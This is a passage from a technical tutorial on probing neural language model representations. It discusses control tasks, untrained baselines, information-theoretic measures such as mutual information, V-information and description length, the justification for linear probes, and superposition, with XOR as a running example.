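| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

With the linear probe, layer 2 is 0.6 points less accurate than layer 1 and 5.4 points more selective. Control accuracy, which is accuracy minus selectivity, falls from 71.2 on layer 1 to 65.2 on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to layer 1 being closer to the original word vectors, which makes it easier for a probe to identify the word. Since the word alone usually gives the right tag, layer 1's higher accuracy may reflect easier access to word identity rather than a better encoding of parts of speech.

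Layer 2's higher selectivity doesn't show that it encodes parts of speech better than layer 1. Selectivity is higher only because the control score fell, and real accuracy fell too. Hewitt and Liang leave open which layer is better. They also describe layer 2's advantage as consistent across all probes and both tasks, but the bilinear probe on dependency edges is an exception, with a selectivity of 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2.

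### Untrained networks as a baseline

A control task keeps the vectors and changes the labels. An untrained baseline, like the random ELMo of Liu and colleagues, does the reverse. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared LSTM encoders before and after training. Layer 0 holds a vector for each word on its own, and the numbers are accuracies:

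| Encoder | Part of speech, layers 0 / 1 / 2 | Supertags, layers 0 / 1 / 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 90.2 / 93.7 / 90.5 | 71.6 / 85.4 / 83.5 |
| Trained to predict words in both directions | 90.2 / 96.1 / 96.4 | 71.6 / 92.0 / 92.5 |
| Trained to predict the next sentence | 89.9 / 88.6 / 44.3 | 71.1 / 81.0 / 45.3 |

The untrained layer 1 scores 3.5 points higher than layer 0 on parts of speech and 13.8 higher on supertags. An LSTM mixes information about neighbouring words into each vector even when its weights are random, and the probe can learn to use it. Training on word prediction adds a further 2.4 points on parts of speech and 6.6 on supertags at layer 1. Without the untrained encoder for comparison, one might credit the whole improvement over layer 0 to training. Training can also make a property harder to extract, as it did in the encoder trained on next sentences.

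According to Hewitt and Liang, Zhang and Bowman found that the trained encoders outperformed untrained ones by a much larger margin when the probe had fewer training examples. Zhang and Bowman also trained probes to identify nearby words, and these probes did best with untrained encoders. Both results suggest that memorising words explains much of the untrained encoder's score.

Conneau and colleagues ran a similar check with MLP probes. In one task, the probe had to detect whether a noun or verb in a sentence had been replaced with another word, and guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. The probe scored 73.2 percent on an encoder trained to translate English into French and 73.3 percent on an untrained encoder of the same design. Its accuracy therefore did not depend on translation training, although both encoders used pretrained word vectors.

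An untrained baseline uses the real task, so it includes any general rules the probe learns and any combinations it computes from the words, as well as what it memorises. A control task omits the rules and combinations. Hewitt and Liang also ran MLPs on the untrained LSTM, which Liu and colleagues did not. On dependency edges, the MLP beats the bilinear probe by 6.6 points with the untrained LSTM and by 2.8 points with ELMo's layer 1. In both cases it removes roughly three in ten of the bilinear probe's mistakes. Since an MLP can gain this much without a trained LSTM, its gain on ELMo is weak evidence that training stored grammar in a nonlinear form.

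Comparing accuracy alone with an untrained baseline can understate what a network has learned, because untrained networks preserve word identity so well. A linear probe tags parts of speech almost as accurately from the untrained LSTM as from ELMo's layer 2 (96.3 and 96.6). But its selectivity is much higher on layer 2 (31.4, against 20.6 on the untrained LSTM), which indicates that the probe relies less on memorised words there. Linear probes can also succeed on untrained vision networks.

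Controls on the labels and on the vectors also do not reliably favour the same probes. In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) compared selectivity with a measure that replaces the vectors with random ones. They trained probes on multilingual BERT with over 10,000 combinations of settings. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Zhu and Rudzicz call this strong agreement because the correlations between accuracy-based and loss-based versions of the same measure were about as low, but the two controls would still often rank probes quite differently.

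### Combining features without memorising

Selectivity measures how well a probe can memorise words, but a probe can also compute a new feature by combining simpler ones, which may take very few weights. The MLP that solved XOR earlier had only two hidden units and nine parameters. Its input vector contained only a and b, so the MLP computed XOR itself. But it could memorise tags for a handful of words at most, so it would score low on any control task with a large vocabulary.

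Gurnee and colleagues warn against concluding that a network represents a feature nonlinearly just because an MLP finds it and a linear probe does not. The network may represent simpler features as directions, and the MLP may compute the feature from them. They add that a linear probe can also combine simpler features. Given one direction for "red" and another for "triangle", it can detect red triangles even if the network has no feature for them.

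Gurnee and colleagues use linear probes limited to at most a fixed number of neurons, which leaves little room for memorising. They found individual neurons that respond to a person's gender and others that respond to whether the person is alive. A network might represent a living female soccer player through three such neurons, one for each property. A probe for such players would then succeed using all three neurons but fail using only one. Gurnee and colleagues note that the same pattern could arise if the network stored a single feature across several neurons, so even a very small probe can leave open whether it found the feature or computed it.

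Choosing test words carefully has the same limitation. In their task on the tense of a sentence's main verb, Conneau and colleagues let no verb form occur in both the training and test sentences, so a probe can't succeed by remembering that "lied" is past. But it can still use the other verbs in the sentence, which usually have the same tense, and combine whatever simpler features the vector contains.

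Hewitt and Liang may have observed a probe combining features on real text. They compared ten MLPs with ten linear probes, and the MLPs more often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, when the correct tag is singular. They suspect that the MLP detected signs of a plural and signs of a proper noun separately and combined them, which a linear probe is less able to do. The MLPs were better at other distinctions, especially between adjectives and nouns before another noun.

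Researchers still choose linear probes for this reason. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, gave language models written descriptions of someone turning in a room and probed for the direction the person ended up facing. They used linear probes because a nonlinear probe might solve the task itself. For example, if every turn is either 0 or 180 degrees, the final direction after two turns is an XOR: the person faces backwards only if exactly one turn was 180 degrees. An MLP probe could therefore compute the final direction from a vector that records only the turns, even if the model computes it at a later layer or never does.

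Yang and colleagues also tried MLP probes, which were more accurate. With either type of probe, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was trained on images and text, did better than the text-only LLaMA2-7B, and accuracy for the Qwen model rose until layer 20 and then fell. So their comparison between models and layers doesn't depend on the choice of probe. The MLP probes' extra accuracy is harder to interpret, since it could come from directions that the model had computed or from the MLP adding up the turns.

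### When low selectivity proves little

Control tasks can also count against a probe that has found a real feature. If a network stores a property in a form that takes many hidden units to decode, only a large probe will succeed, and large probes are usually good at memorising too. The probe's low selectivity shows only that it could have memorised. The words in Conneau and colleagues' autoencoder may be such a case. A probe strong enough to recover them might have very low selectivity, even though storing them would have helped the autoencoder in training.

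Zhu and Rudzicz defend the distinction between a rich representation and a probe that learns the task, which Pimentel and colleagues had rejected in 2020. They write the probe's average loss, in bits, as

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label T before we observe the vector R. The mutual information I(T; R) is how much the vector reduces that uncertainty. KL measures how much worse the probe's predictions are than the best the vector allows. Zhu and Rudzicz argue that a low loss can come from high mutual information, meaning a rich representation, or from low KL, meaning a probe that has learned the task.

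The XOR example shows why finding a feature and computing it are not really alternatives. The label has 1 bit of uncertainty, and the vector (a, b) supplies exactly 1 bit about it. A perfect MLP has zero KL and zero loss, while the linear probe has 1 bit of each. KL cannot be negative, so a probe cannot make up for information that the vector lacks. A loss near zero requires both enough information and a probe that can use it. Hewitt and Liang worry about whether the network or the probe did the computing, which none of the three terms in the loss measures.

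## Can the amount of information settle what a representation contains?

Hewitt and Liang asked whether an accurate probe has found a property in the vectors or has learned the task itself. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, answered that there is no difference. They defined probing as estimating mutual information, the number of bits the activation vector supplies about the property. By this definition, researchers should always use the best-performing probe they can train, however large.

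### Why a better probe gives a better estimate

The uncertainty about the label, H(T), is its entropy:

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log2 p(t)

Sixteen equally common tags would have an entropy of 4 bits. The English corpus that Pimentel and colleagues used has 16 part-of-speech tags, some much more common than others, and its entropy is 3.61 bits. The conditional entropy H(T | R) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the vector R. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

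I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Nobody can calculate H(T | R) directly, because that would require the true probability of every tag given every vector. In Zhu and Rudzicz's formula, though, the average loss of a probe q equals H(T | R) + KL. Since KL is never negative, the loss is never smaller than H(T | R), and

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − loss of q

Every probe thus gives a lower bound on the mutual information. The best probe that Pimentel and colleagues trained on BERT's vectors for English had a loss of 0.23 bits, so the vectors supply at least about 3.61 − 0.23 = 3.38 bits. A worse probe with a loss of 0.50 would give a bound of 3.11 bits, which is also correct but less informative. (The bound applies to the expected loss, so an estimate from a finite test set can be slightly too high.)

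Researchers still use a probe's loss to estimate uncertainty. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) does this to estimate how much uncertainty about a set of objects remains given a network's vector. It probes for one object at a time, given the previous ones, and adds up the losses. It also compares linear, quadratic, deep and attention probes, since any of them might come closest to the true value.

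Pimentel and colleagues also criticised selectivity because it favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language. They objected that control tasks remove the ambiguity of real language, in which a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb.

### Why the vectors hold as much information as the sentence

The second result of Pimentel and colleagues is more surprising. It uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If someone computes f(X) from X, the result cannot tell them more about T than X did:

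I(T; f(X)) ≤ I(T; X)

The argument has three steps:

1. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence S alone, so I(T; BERT(S)) ≤ I(T; S).
2. If no two sentences get the same vectors, some function maps the vectors back to the sentence. Applying the inequality to that function gives I(T; S) ≤ I(T; BERT(S)).
3. Both can hold only if I(T; BERT(S)) = I(T; S).

The vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that looking for syntax in them is "nonsensical" if we measure it by mutual information, because we know the answer in advance.

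They considered the assumption of distinct vectors mild. There are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so an exact coincidence is extremely unlikely. They assumed this of each token's vector, so a single vector would identify the whole sentence and the token's position in it. If this is true of ELMo, the vector for a single word contains all the sentence's information about conjuncts. Liu and colleagues would then be wrong that the information was missing, at least in the sense of mutual information.

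In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues later proved a version of the assumption for decoder-only transformers, the type behind most current language models. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their last-token vectors is a very smooth function of the network's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that random initialization has probability zero of choosing. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different vectors. They also prove that gradient descent doesn't move the weights into the probability-zero set.

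In experiments, they compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts for each model and found no two prompts with the same vector. They also recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small without a mistake, using the vectors at every position in a layer. Recovery from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but they had no efficient way to do it.

The proof doesn't cover BERT or ELMo. It also treats weights and activations as real numbers, while computers store them with limited precision. And it concerns only the text that a vector depends on. A decoder-only model computes the vector for "love" in "love is blind" before it processes "is blind", so the vector can't contain information about those words.

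Within these limits, the result implies that if the preceding text determines a property, missing information cannot explain a probe's failure to detect it.

### Mutual information cannot detect a parse

Suppose one network computes a sentence's grammatical structure and stores it along with the words, while another only copies the words. Both sets of vectors determine the sentence, so both have the same mutual information with every grammatical label. Similarly, in the XOR example, (a, b) and (a, b, ab) both carry 1 bit of information about XOR.

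Nikolaou and colleagues' proof also applies to a transformer with random weights, so its vectors contain all the information in the prompt before any training. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the proof to a model's output probabilities for the next token. By this measure, even those probabilities contain all the syntax in the prompt.

Mutual information ignores how the vectors are arranged, so any nonzero difference between two vectors counts as much as a large one. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the vectors for the two closest prompts in Nikolaou and colleagues' sample were only 0.001 apart, and that difference counts in full.

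### What Pimentel and colleagues measured in eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues nevertheless ran experiments to test their method of estimation. They asked how much BERT's vectors add to knowing the word alone. For comparison they used fastText, a set of static word vectors like GloVe. The gain from BERT is

gain = H(T | fastText vector) − H(T | BERT vector)

They estimated each term with a deep MLP, choosing the best of 50 probes. In one task the probe predicted a word's part of speech. In the other it received two grammatically connected words and predicted the type of connection, such as subject or object. The table gives the gain in bits and as a share of H(T).

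| Language | Part of speech | Dependency label |
|---|---|---|
| Basque | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.13 (3.1%) |
| Czech | 0.02 (0.5%) | 0.17 (4.1%) |
| English | 0.16 (4.4%) | 0.55 (12.2%) |
| Finnish | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.10 (2.2%) |
| Indonesian | −0.03 (−0.8%) | 0.36 (8.6%) |
| Korean | 0.27 (8.8%) | 0.36 (8.7%) |
| Marathi | 0.14 (4.4%) | 0.26 (6.5%) |
| Tamil | −0.11 (−3.5%) | 0.06 (1.6%) |
| Telugu | −0.00 (−0.1%) | 0.23 (6.2%) |
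| Turkish | −0.13 (−4.2%) | 0.05 (1.2%) |
| Urdu | 0.09 (2.8%) | 0.30 (8.0%) |

BERT does better than fastText on parts of speech in only five of the eleven languages. It does better on dependency labels in all eleven, but by at most 12 percent. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that BERT does not seem to encode much more about syntax than a simple baseline.

The percentages understate BERT's advantage because they are shares of the total uncertainty, most of which the word alone removes. For English dependency labels, fastText leaves 1.00 bit of uncertainty and BERT leaves 0.45, so BERT removes more than half of the uncertainty that remains with fastText.

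The negative gains cannot be correct as estimates of mutual information. A BERT vector identifies the word, so it must be at least as informative as the word's fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues explain that the probes had too little data to learn this from BERT's vectors. In the same experiment, they also gave each word its own arbitrary vector, which identifies the word just as its fastText vector does. The remaining uncertainty about English parts of speech should therefore have been the same for both, but the estimates were 0.64 bits for the arbitrary vectors and 0.39 for fastText.

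The experiments therefore partly measured how easily a probe could learn from each kind of vector. Pimentel and colleagues recommended that future work define this "ease of extraction" rigorously.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) offer such a definition in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They start with the example of an intercepted message in code. The message has high mutual information with the enemy's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but it is useless to anyone else.

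Xu and colleagues therefore specify a family V of predictors that the observer can use, such as all linear probes. The family must allow the observer to ignore the vector and make the same prediction every time. H_V(T | R) is the lowest average loss that any member of V can approach when it receives the vector, and H_V(T) is the lowest without the vector. The usable information, or V-information, is

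I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

If V, the set of allowed predictors, contains every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, the loss of a well-trained linear probe estimates V-information directly, though it estimates mutual information poorly. For numerical properties, V-information under a suitable linear family is a multiple of R², the share of variance explained.

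Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is notoriously hard to estimate for long vectors. Xu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error in estimating usable information when V is not too complex. That limit typically halves with four times as much data.

Processing can increase usable information, but by the data-processing inequality, it cannot increase mutual information. An observer with unlimited computing power gains no information from seeing a message decrypted, because they could have decrypted it themselves. An observer limited to V may be unable to decrypt it. If V contains ordinary language-processing programs, the encrypted text supplies almost no usable information about the message's topic, while the decrypted text may supply a lot.

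The vector (a, b) has 1 bit of mutual information with a XOR b. Logistic regression has a loss of 1 bit with or without the vector, so its usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

Now suppose the next layer computes u = ReLU(a + b) and v = ReLU(a + b − 1). Logistic regression can use the score k(u − 2v − ½), which is k/2 when exactly one of a and b is 1 and −k/2 otherwise. The loss in all four cases is log2(1 + e^(−k/2)), which is 0.45 bits for k = 2 and about 0.01 bits for k = 10. It approaches zero as k grows, so the usable information is 1 bit.

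The result also depends on which probes count as linear. Another linear family could divide the vectors with a flat boundary and assign any probability to each side. Its best boundary on (a, b) separates (0, 0) from the other three cases. The answer is then certain for (0, 0), and "yes" has a probability of two thirds for the other three. The average loss is 0.69 bits, so this family extracts 0.31 bits, while logistic regression extracts none.

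| Family V | From (a, b) | From (u, v) |
|---|---|---|
| All predictors (mutual information) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Flat boundary, any probability on each side | 0.31 bits | 1 bit |
| Logistic regression | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Unlike mutual information, V-information can thus reflect the computation a network does between two layers. But it can't show that the network did this computation if the probes in V can do it too. If V consisted of MLP probes, the V-information would be 1 bit at both layers.

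### Counting the cost of learning the labels

Usable information depends on the best predictor in V, no matter how much data it takes to find it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, include that effort in the measure. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the vectors, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send the labels to Bob in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message because labels to which it gives high probability need few bits, but Bob needs the probe as well.

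In the online code, Bob trains the probe himself from the labels he has received. Alice sends the first 0.1 percent of the labels without a probe. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its probabilities to encode the labels up to 0.2 percent of the data. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue to 0.4 percent, 0.8 percent and eventually 100 percent. The total length is

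L = t₁ log2 K − Σᵢ log2 pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their vectors)

K is the number of possible labels, tᵢ is the number of labels sent by the end of step i, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples. The sum has one term for each block after the first. The code is short when the probe learns quickly, because the early blocks take many bits to send if the probe needs most of the data.

Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech data and control task, using an MLP probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units:

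| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control | Code length in kilobits, real / control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

On layer 0, the probe predicts the random tags more accurately than the real ones, but the random tags take 75 percent more bits to send. On layer 1, sending the real tags takes about 0.1 bits per word with the probe, compared with 5.5 bits without one.

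Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights and uses more bits to send them more precisely. Training removes units that would add more bits to the message than they save. For the probe on layer 1, the two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for real tags, and to 272 and 260 for random ones. This code and the previous one gave similar results.

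Code length was more stable than accuracy. Layer 1 was more accurate than layer 2 with one random seed and less accurate with another, but its code was shorter in every run. Code length therefore favours layer 1, whereas Hewitt and Liang's selectivity favoured layer 2 because layer 2 had a lower control score.

In a second experiment, Voita and Titov replaced the weights above layer 0 with random ones. The table gives the online code length in kilobits, with accuracy in brackets. This experiment used different datasets, so its code lengths are not comparable with those above.

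| Task | Layer 0 | Layer 1, random weights | Layer 1, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 462 (91.3%) | 294 (95.7%) | 192 (97.8%) |
| Type of phrase | 1,149 (75.9%) | 1,081 (77.6%) | 570 (86.4%) |
| Do two phrases refer to the same thing? | 60 (89.9%) | 65 (90.7%) | 51 (92.9%) |

For parts of speech, training improves accuracy by only 2.1 points but shortens the code by about a third. In the last row, random weights give higher accuracy than layer 0 but a longer code.

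Description length is good for detecting memorisation, since a list of random tags takes many bits to send. It is less useful for detecting a probe that computes a simple feature itself. With a million examples of XOR, the first 1,000 labels take 1,000 bits whether a network's vectors are (a, b) or (a, b, ab). An MLP probe could probably learn XOR from those 1,000 examples, and the remaining labels would then take very few bits in either case. The two code lengths would be almost the same, although only the network with vectors (a, b, ab) computed the product.

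### Trading accuracy against complexity

Pareto probing measures a probe's accuracy and complexity separately. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (*Pareto Probing*, 2020) train many probes on the same vectors and keep those for which no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. These probes form a curve, and the area under it, called the Pareto hypervolume, summarises how well probes of different complexity perform.

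Judging representations only by a probe's accuracy or only by its simplicity gives poor comparisons. Seeking only the highest accuracy turns probing into ordinary tagging research. If only simple probes count, vectors that merely identify the word do best, because a simple probe can use little else. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, such vectors gave more accurate part-of-speech tagging than BERT at every level of probe complexity, measured by the size of a linear probe's weights. A lookup table tagged 86 percent of English words correctly.

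Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues recommended harder tasks for this reason. When the probe had to predict the grammatical structure of a whole sentence, the hypervolume for English was 0.57 with BERT and 0.40 with fastText. In Marathi, BERT was still slightly behind, with 0.25 against 0.27 for fastText. They warned that results also depend on how one measures the probe's complexity. Their measures included the size of the weights, the rank of the weight matrix and the probe's ability to memorise shuffled labels.

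### Information for an observer with limited data

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, instead limit what the observer knows about the task. The observer starts with prior beliefs about the probe's weights and updates them on N labelled examples, written d_N. The Bayesian mutual information is

I_θ(R → T | d_N) = H_θ(T | d_N) − H_θ(T | R, d_N)

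Both terms are average losses on real data, the first without the vector and the second with it. The subscript θ marks the observer's beliefs. The difference starts at zero and can become negative if the vector misleads the observer. Under certain conditions, the difference approaches mutual information with unlimited data if the observer's family of predictors includes the true probabilities, and V-information if it does not.

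With little training data, the probe predicted English dependency labels worse from the vectors of BERT and two of its successors, RoBERTa and ALBERT, than with no vector at all, because it overfitted these long vectors. Even with so little data, fastText vectors helped. With more data, ALBERT's vectors supplied the most information. Pimentel and Cotterell also found part-of-speech tagging hard enough to be informative when examples are scarce, so they disagreed with the call for harder tasks.

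### What fixes the family V?

The usable information in (a, b) about XOR is 0 or 1 bit depending on V, the family of allowed probes, and neither the vectors nor the labels determine which V to use. One option is to base V on what the network's next layer can compute. A single unit in that layer can't compute XOR from a and b, but several further layers together can, so what the network can use depends on whether we consider one unit or the rest of the network.

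The reader can also be an experimenter who wants to build a detector and can choose any family of probes that is fast enough and for which there is enough training data. V-information then measures how well such a detector could work, whether or not the network uses the property.

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, use part of a trained network to help define V. They keep its task head, the part that turns a vector into a prediction, and train a map that converts another network's vectors into inputs for that head. V consists of the head alone and the head combined with each map they allow. They find that two representations can look different when the allowed maps are rigid but identical when the maps are more flexible.

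For example, a linear head might compute XOR from (a, b, ab). To use this head on (a, b), a map has to compute the product ab. No linear map can do this, so the usable information is 0 bits if only linear maps are allowed. A map with hidden units can compute ab, which raises the usable information to 1 bit. The trained head fixes only part of V, so the experimenter still has to decide which maps to allow.

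## Why give linear readouts special standing?

Usable information depends on which probes an observer may use, and researchers most often allow only linear ones. Simplicity is one reason, but not a sufficient one, since an MLP with ten hidden units is also small. Researchers have based stronger arguments on what a neuron can compute, how neuroscientists define explicit information, and what survives a change of coordinates.

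### What a single neuron can read

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the mechanical argument. A neuron, like a linear probe, starts from a weighted sum of its inputs. If a linear probe detects a feature in the representation h using weights w and a constant c, a neuron in the next layer could use the same values, and its output ReLU(w·h + c) would be positive exactly when the feature is present. If no linear probe can detect the feature, no single neuron in that layer can either. For example, a neuron that receives (a, b) cannot detect a XOR b, but one that receives (a, b, ab) can.

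Elhage and colleagues also expect networks to tend to use linear codes. A neuron's output rises as its input matches its weights more closely, so a layer naturally produces linearly coded features. Storing features as separate directions may also help a network generalize to inputs unlike those in training. Elhage and colleagues concede that a network can read a nonlinear code over several layers, but they suspect that such codes are generally inefficient.

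Neuroscientists had applied a similar criterion to the brain. DiCarlo and Cox argued in 2007 that the retina's response already contains the information needed to recognise an object, but in a tangled form. Later visual areas untangle it until a weighted sum of neural responses can distinguish one object from another. Kriegeskorte has used the word "explicit" for information that a downstream neuron can read out linearly. This defines one useful kind of availability, and it simplifies real neurons by treating them as devices that add up their inputs. A brain or a network may still contain information that its neurons cannot read in this way.

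### What it costs to read a nonlinear code

A single transformer layer can read XOR from (a, b), even though no single neuron can. Reading XOR takes two hidden units and a second weighted sum. The layer's MLP step has a hidden layer, so it can compute XOR from its input and add the result to its output.

Other parts of a transformer are also nonlinear. Attention sets how much information to copy from one token to another by multiplying activations of the two tokens and adding up the products. If one token's vector contains a and the other's contains b, the amount copied can depend on the product ab. Normalisation, which most current models apply before each step, rescales the vector to a standard length. If a feature is present when the vector points within 45 degrees of some direction, the boundary around these vectors is a cone, so a linear probe on the original vector fails. After rescaling,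 a weighted sum and a threshold are enough to detect the feature.

These operations use hidden units that could otherwise compute other features. They may still be worthwhile, depending on how useful the decoded feature is and how many units are available.

Limiting the probe to one step is also somewhat arbitrary, since dozens of layers may follow. But a probe as powerful as all those layers could solve the task itself. The mechanical argument therefore supports only the claim that a linearly decodable feature is available to the next neuron, and gives no reason to call other features absent.

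### What survives a change of coordinates

The numbers in an activation vector partly reflect an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Elhage and colleagues give the example of multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix M and the weights applied to those vectors by the inverse of M. This changes the vectors but not the model's outputs, so a claim about what the vectors represent should arguably hold both before and after the change.

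Whether a feature is linearly decodable does not depend on the basis used to describe the activations. If we replace (a, b) with s = a + b and d = a − b, a probe with the score 3a + b becomes one with the score 2s + d, which gives every input the same score. What a probe can decode from only one activation does depend on the basis, because it could read a from the original vector, but recovering a from the new one requires both s and d.

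To work out what this requirement implies, Lee and Kondor first considered two models that each compute output scores from the final activation vector with a linear map, and that give identical scores for every input. If the vectors span the whole space and neither map loses a dimension, an invertible linear map must relate one model's vectors to the other's. If the output step adds constants, the vectors may also differ by a fixed shift, which makes the relation an affine transformation.

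They then looked for families of probe scores that meet two conditions:

- **Invariance.** If a score belongs to the family, so does the same score after any affine change of coordinates.
- **Simplicity.** The family is a finite-dimensional linear space, meaning that all its members are weighted sums of a fixed, finite list of functions.

Invariance alone excludes too little, because the family of all continuous functions satisfies it. Together, the conditions leave only the family containing just the zero function and the families of all polynomials up to a given degree, where degree 1 gives the linear probes.

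ReLU functions are excluded because shifting the coordinate x turns ReLU(x) into ReLU(x − 1), ReLU(x − 2) and so on without end. None of these is a weighted sum of the others, so no finite list of functions can produce them all as weighted sums. A polynomial keeps its degree under a shift or an invertible linear change of coordinates. For example, in the coordinates s = a + b and d = a − b, the product ab becomes (s² − d²)/4, which still has degree 2.

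The theorem gives a principled reason to use linear probes, but it admits quadratic and cubic probes on the same terms and provides no rule for choosing the degree. Invariance doesn't rule out MLP probes either, because an MLP with ten hidden units can absorb any affine change into its first layer. Such MLPs fail the simplicity condition because the sum of two of them generally needs twenty hidden units. Someone who measured simplicity by the number of hidden units could keep both invariance and MLPs.

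Full quadratic probes have many coefficients, so Lee and Kondor also use low-rank ones. The simplest multiplies two weighted sums of the activations, and it keeps that form under any invertible linear change of coordinates. A probe restricted to a few chosen squares and products does not keep its form, as the example of ab shows. In a test with 64 activations and 20 random affine changes of coordinates, Lee and Kondor converted a full quadratic probe to each new set of coordinates and reproduced its scores almost exactly. A probe limited to the 50 products that had mattered most in the old coordinates did much worse than always predicting the average.

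Lee and Kondor's language experiment illustrates a limit of what invariance can guarantee. The task was to decide whether a subject and a verb agree in number, meaning that both are singular or both are plural, which is the opposite of XOR. They trained linear probes on each word's vector from three small Pythia language models and combined the probes' scores in different ways. The table gives the probability that the combined probe ranks a random agreeing pair above a random disagreeing one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

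| Model | Linear combination | Full quadratic | One product of two weighted sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

The full quadratic version overfitted, and the single product did best. But the subject and verb in each pair came from different sentences, so the language model could not have compared them. Its representations encoded the grammatical number of each word, and the probe computed the agreement. Probes in an invariant family can therefore still compute a feature themselves instead of reading it from the representation.

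The theorem about affine changes also covers only the final layer. In a layer that applies ReLU to each activation separately, mixing the activations doesn't usually give an equivalent network. Elhage and colleagues say such a layer has a privileged basis, in which individual neurons have a special status. Lee and Kondor accept that middle layers may have weaker or only approximate symmetries, and that these could allow richer families of probes.

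### The linear representation hypothesis

The arguments so far concern how an observer or a neuron reads a vector. The linear representation hypothesis, in its best-known form, concerns how the network encodes features in it. Elhage and colleagues call a representation linear if each feature i has its own direction aᵢ and the activation vector is the sum

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Here zᵢ is the value of feature i, such as 1 if the text is about dogs and 0 if it isn't. The features can be complicated functions of the text, but the vector is a linear function of their values.

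Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that used the hypothesis by name up to December 2025, 447 of them from that year. Many relied on it to justify linear methods without testing it. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak one, that they represent some of them this way. Counterexamples such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, already contradict the strong version. No counterexample can refute the weak version, because it doesn't specify which features are represented as directions.

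Lee and colleagues therefore propose a definition for one feature at a time. It fixes the model, the layer, the data and the feature, including a measure of error and a tolerance ε. The network linearly represents the feature in that setting if there are weights W and constants b such that

average error of (Wh + b) ≤ ε

A separate clause concerns whether the model uses the feature, which an experimenter tests by changing the vector and observing the output.

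The XOR example shows why the definition has to include the data. Suppose ε is 5 percent and all four cases are equally common. The vector (a, b) then fails the definition, because the best linear rule has an error of 25 percent. If the case (1, 1) never occurs, the rule "yes if a + b > 0" makes no mistakes, so the same vector meets the definition.

This definition makes the hypothesis testable, but it also changes what the hypothesis claims. A good linear probe score now counts as linear representation by definition, regardless of how the network encodes the feature. The original hypothesis made a claim about the sum z₁a₁ + … + zₘaₘ, which a probe score can support but not establish.

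*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes "linear representation", meaning the sum, from "linear accessibility", meaning that a weighted sum of activations can recover each feature's value. Linear accessibility is linear decodability stated for numerical values. Earlier work often treated the two as equivalent. Elhage and colleagues did so in their mechanical argument that a neuron can select any feature the previous layer represents linearly.

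The theory of why networks would encode features linearly is also incomplete. According to Lee and colleagues, mathematical results show that training on next-token prediction promotes linear structure in the last layer. But experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, where those results don't apply. Why some features become linear and others don't is still unknown. One clue is that relations whose terms often appear together in the training data, such as country and capital, tend to be linear, while those whose terms appear together less often, such as company and CEO, tend not to be.

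### Five features in two dimensions

Linear representation would imply linear decodability if every feature had its own dimension. But a network may represent more features than it has dimensions, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. If few features are present at once, they may interfere little with one another.

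Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five features in two activations. When the features were often present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and did not store the other three. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

The pentagon is small enough to check by hand. Let each direction have length 1 and number them in order around the pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by cos 72° = 0.31. Directions further apart are separated by 144 degrees and overlap by cos 144° = −0.81. The obvious linear probe for feature 1 uses that feature's own direction as its weights. Its reading is the value of feature 1 plus the overlap with every other feature present:

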